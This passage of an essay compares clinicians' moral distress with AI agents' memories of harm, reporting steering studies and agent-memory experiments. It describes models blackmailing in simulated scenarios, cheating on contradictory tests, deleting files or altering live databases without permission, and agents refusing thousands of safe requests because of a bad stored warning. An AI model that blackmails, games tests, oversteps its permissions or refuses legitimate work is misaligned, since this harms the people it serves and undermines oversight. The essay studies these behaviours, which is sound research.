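Numbness in nurses seems to follow from distress they can't act on, but agents can stop noticing problems without any distress. After agents had updated outdated software tests, Liang and colleagues gave them a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When the agents had notes from the earlier repairs, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's hardly changed. This resembles what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see an unsafe practice as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Unlike those unsafe practices,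 though, the agents' earlier repairs were correct.

### What emotion representations suggest about distressed memories

Researchers at Anthropic have found one way emotional wording might affect a model's conduct. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used stories about characters who felt each emotion to identify a matching pattern, or vector, in the model's activations. They could strengthen or weaken each representation by adding or subtracting its vector while the model worked, a technique called steering.

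*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) recounts a test that placed Claude in a simulated company where it could blackmail somebody. Without steering, Claude did so 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers steered it toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they steered it in the opposite direction.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, an independent test on Gemma 3 12B, had a similar result. Steering toward calm cut blackmail from 67% to 13%, and steering toward desperation raised it to 80%. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise could easily be due to chance, but the fall probably isn't.

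Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that, for the kind of harm the database agent caused, a calm memory is not always safer than a distressed one. Anthropic took real transcripts in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database, and cut them off just before the destructive step. It then had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from that point under various kinds of steering. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering toward "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect.

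This gives some support to Mopgar's view that a painful memory can make an agent stop and think. However, strengthening traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" also made the model deliberate more and destroy less, without any distress. Since every transcript led up to a destructive action, the experiment couldn't show whether a paranoid model would also refuse safe deletions.

Desperation seems to matter more when a model is stuck. In one session, a tool returned no output through 847 attempts, and the "desperate" vector gradually became more active as Mythos Preview tried increasingly strange workarounds. In some other cases, Anthropic saw this kind of activity rise before the model cheated on a task. A stored memory that makes the agent's position sound hopeless ("one more mistake and I am finished") might therefore encourage cheating or concealment, while a memory that conveys caution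 might prevent a careless deletion.

None of these experiments tested a memory of harm. The researchers changed the activations directly, whereas a memory is text that the model reads along with much other text. Anthropic also found that the vectors mostly reflect the current context and what the model is about to write, not a lasting state. Distress would therefore end with the session and return only if a passage in memory brought it back, as Mopgar's life story could with every prompt.

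Calmer wording may not be enough to prevent this. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Peiris argues that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. People often use desperate language when they are running out of options, so a "desperate" vector could represent having few options. Peiris points out that steering toward desperation made Claude cheat more while its writing stayed composed. If this is right, a politely worded memory could still cause trouble if it describes an agent with no acceptable way forward. Adding an acceptable option, such as permission to stop and call an engineer, would help more than changing the tone. An operator also couldn't rely on agitated writing to warn of trouble.

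Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude's representations work like emotions, arguing that they change what Claude writes without reorganising how it processes anything. In people, by contrast, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and guilt moves them to repair damage. The Mythos Preview results complicate their argument, because steering changed how often the model stopped to deliberate. Still, a company deciding what to put in an agent's memory needs to know whether the text improves the agent's decisions, and doesn't have to settle whether the effect is an emotion.

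### Adverse moral selection

Harm may also change who remains in a profession. Nikolic gives the example of a resuscitation that fails because nobody ordered a necessary supply. The doctor in charge, who did everything well, is distressed by the death for days, while the colleague who should have placed the order shows no distress. Nikolic proposes that people carry residue when they feel answerable for an outcome, whether or not they caused it. In what Nikolic calls adverse moral selection, these people leave or go numb over time, while those who never felt answerable stay, gain seniority and set the standards for everyone else.

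A small difference in resignations could have a large effect. Suppose half the staff of a hospital feel answerable in this way, and 10% of them leave each year, compared with 5% of the others. If half of the new recruits also feel answerable, their share of the staff gradually falls towards one third. If two thirds of the recruits do, it stays at one half. Nikolic accepts that recruiting more such people, good mentors and good leadership can all prevent the decline.

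Adverse moral selection is a hypothesis that nobody has yet confirmed. Surveys link moral distress with wanting to leave, but they don't show that residue falls mainly on those who feel answerable. Nikolic suggests following clinicians for two to three years to see whether those with the most residue leave, and whether moral sensitivity declines the longer people stay in a unit.

Agents don't resign, but their operators can reset them. Suppose a company runs 100 agents with separate memories. Ten have lost an archive, and eight of those now hesitate before deleting tables. Four of the other ninety also hesitate, for no good reason. An operator who wants faster work resets all twelve. This removes four useless delays, but also eight of the company's ten memories of losing an archive. If the operator then gives new agents a copy of the fastest agent's memory, the whole fleet may inherit the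 habits of an agent that has avoided losses only by luck.

Training could produce something like numbness. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to give calmer answers, its internal signs of negative emotion also weakened. Their tests of mathematics and reasoning didn't measure whether the model had become less likely to notice that it was harming someone. They warn that in more capable models, removing expressions of distress without addressing the cause might not be enough to make them safe.

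Agents have no internal push to leave, however, so this kind of selection depends on what operators do. We don't know how often they reset agents for hesitating. Nikolic warns hospitals against treating a visibly haunted clinician as unfit and an unmoved one as sound. With agents, it is just as possible to make the opposite mistake and take hesitation for good judgment, because a hesitant agent may have learned something important or may be stuck after one unlucky result. If a test copy of the agent checks tables that lack a backup but promptly deletes scratch tables, its hesitation is worth keeping.

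### Editing and copying memories

Operators have more control over an agent's memory than hospitals have over a surgeon's. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that users could see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). A company can also compare copies of an agent with and without a given memory. It can give the lesson from a harm to agents that didn't cause it, whereas a surgeon has to hear about a colleague's mistake and take it seriously to learn from it.

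Editing works only if people find the right text and understand what they are removing. The largest file at the calligraphy business was in an unusual folder, and the first search missed it. Takase also warns that emptying a file can destroy lessons recorded nowhere else. The business set up a temporary place for such lessons, but fourteen accumulated there for one role because nobody had moved them to a permanent place.

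A badly written warning can do much more harm when many copies of an agent share it. A doctor who becomes over-cautious after a patient bleeds affects only that doctor's patients, and can be compared with colleagues who still prescribe. If 2,000 copies of an agent load the same bad warning and each refuses five safe requests a day because of it, there will be 10,000 needless refusals a day and no unaffected copies for comparison. One edit could correct all the copies at once, but if nobody notices the problem for a month, the warning will have caused 300,000 refusals.

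### Is the analogy worthless or close?

Maconochie gives good reasons to doubt that we can learn anything about agents from studies of people who live with having caused harm. An agent acquires its memories without effort, and if developers later train on a conversation that went badly, they change a successor model, so the consequences never affect the agent that acted.

That objection seems right about exhaustion, and probably about guilt that grows on its own over the years. It applies less well to problems such as the hot stove effect, which come from missing evidence rather than suffering. Reading a note about a harm was also enough to make Liang's agents reject sound arguments, and it made no difference to the people whose work they rejected that the agents had only read about the harm.

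Someone could argue instead that the analogy is close, because language models learn from human writing and have representations of human emotions. Some respond to failure with apologies and despair, and they also respond to reassurance. When Soligo and colleagues added encouraging messages to their prompts, Gemma's average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, although about one response in ten still scored 5 or higher.

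Models that learned from similar human writing reacted very differently to rejection once their developers had trained them further. Anthropic found it somewhat unexpected that peaceful feelings made Mythos Preview more destructive. A manager who relied on burnout research might give an agent rest it doesn't need, or try to calm an agent that ought to be more careful. The clinical studies are more useful for deciding what to measure. The Ontario researchers compared each doctor's prescribing before and after a patient's bleed, and a company could likewise compare an agent's deletions before and after the agent lost an archive.
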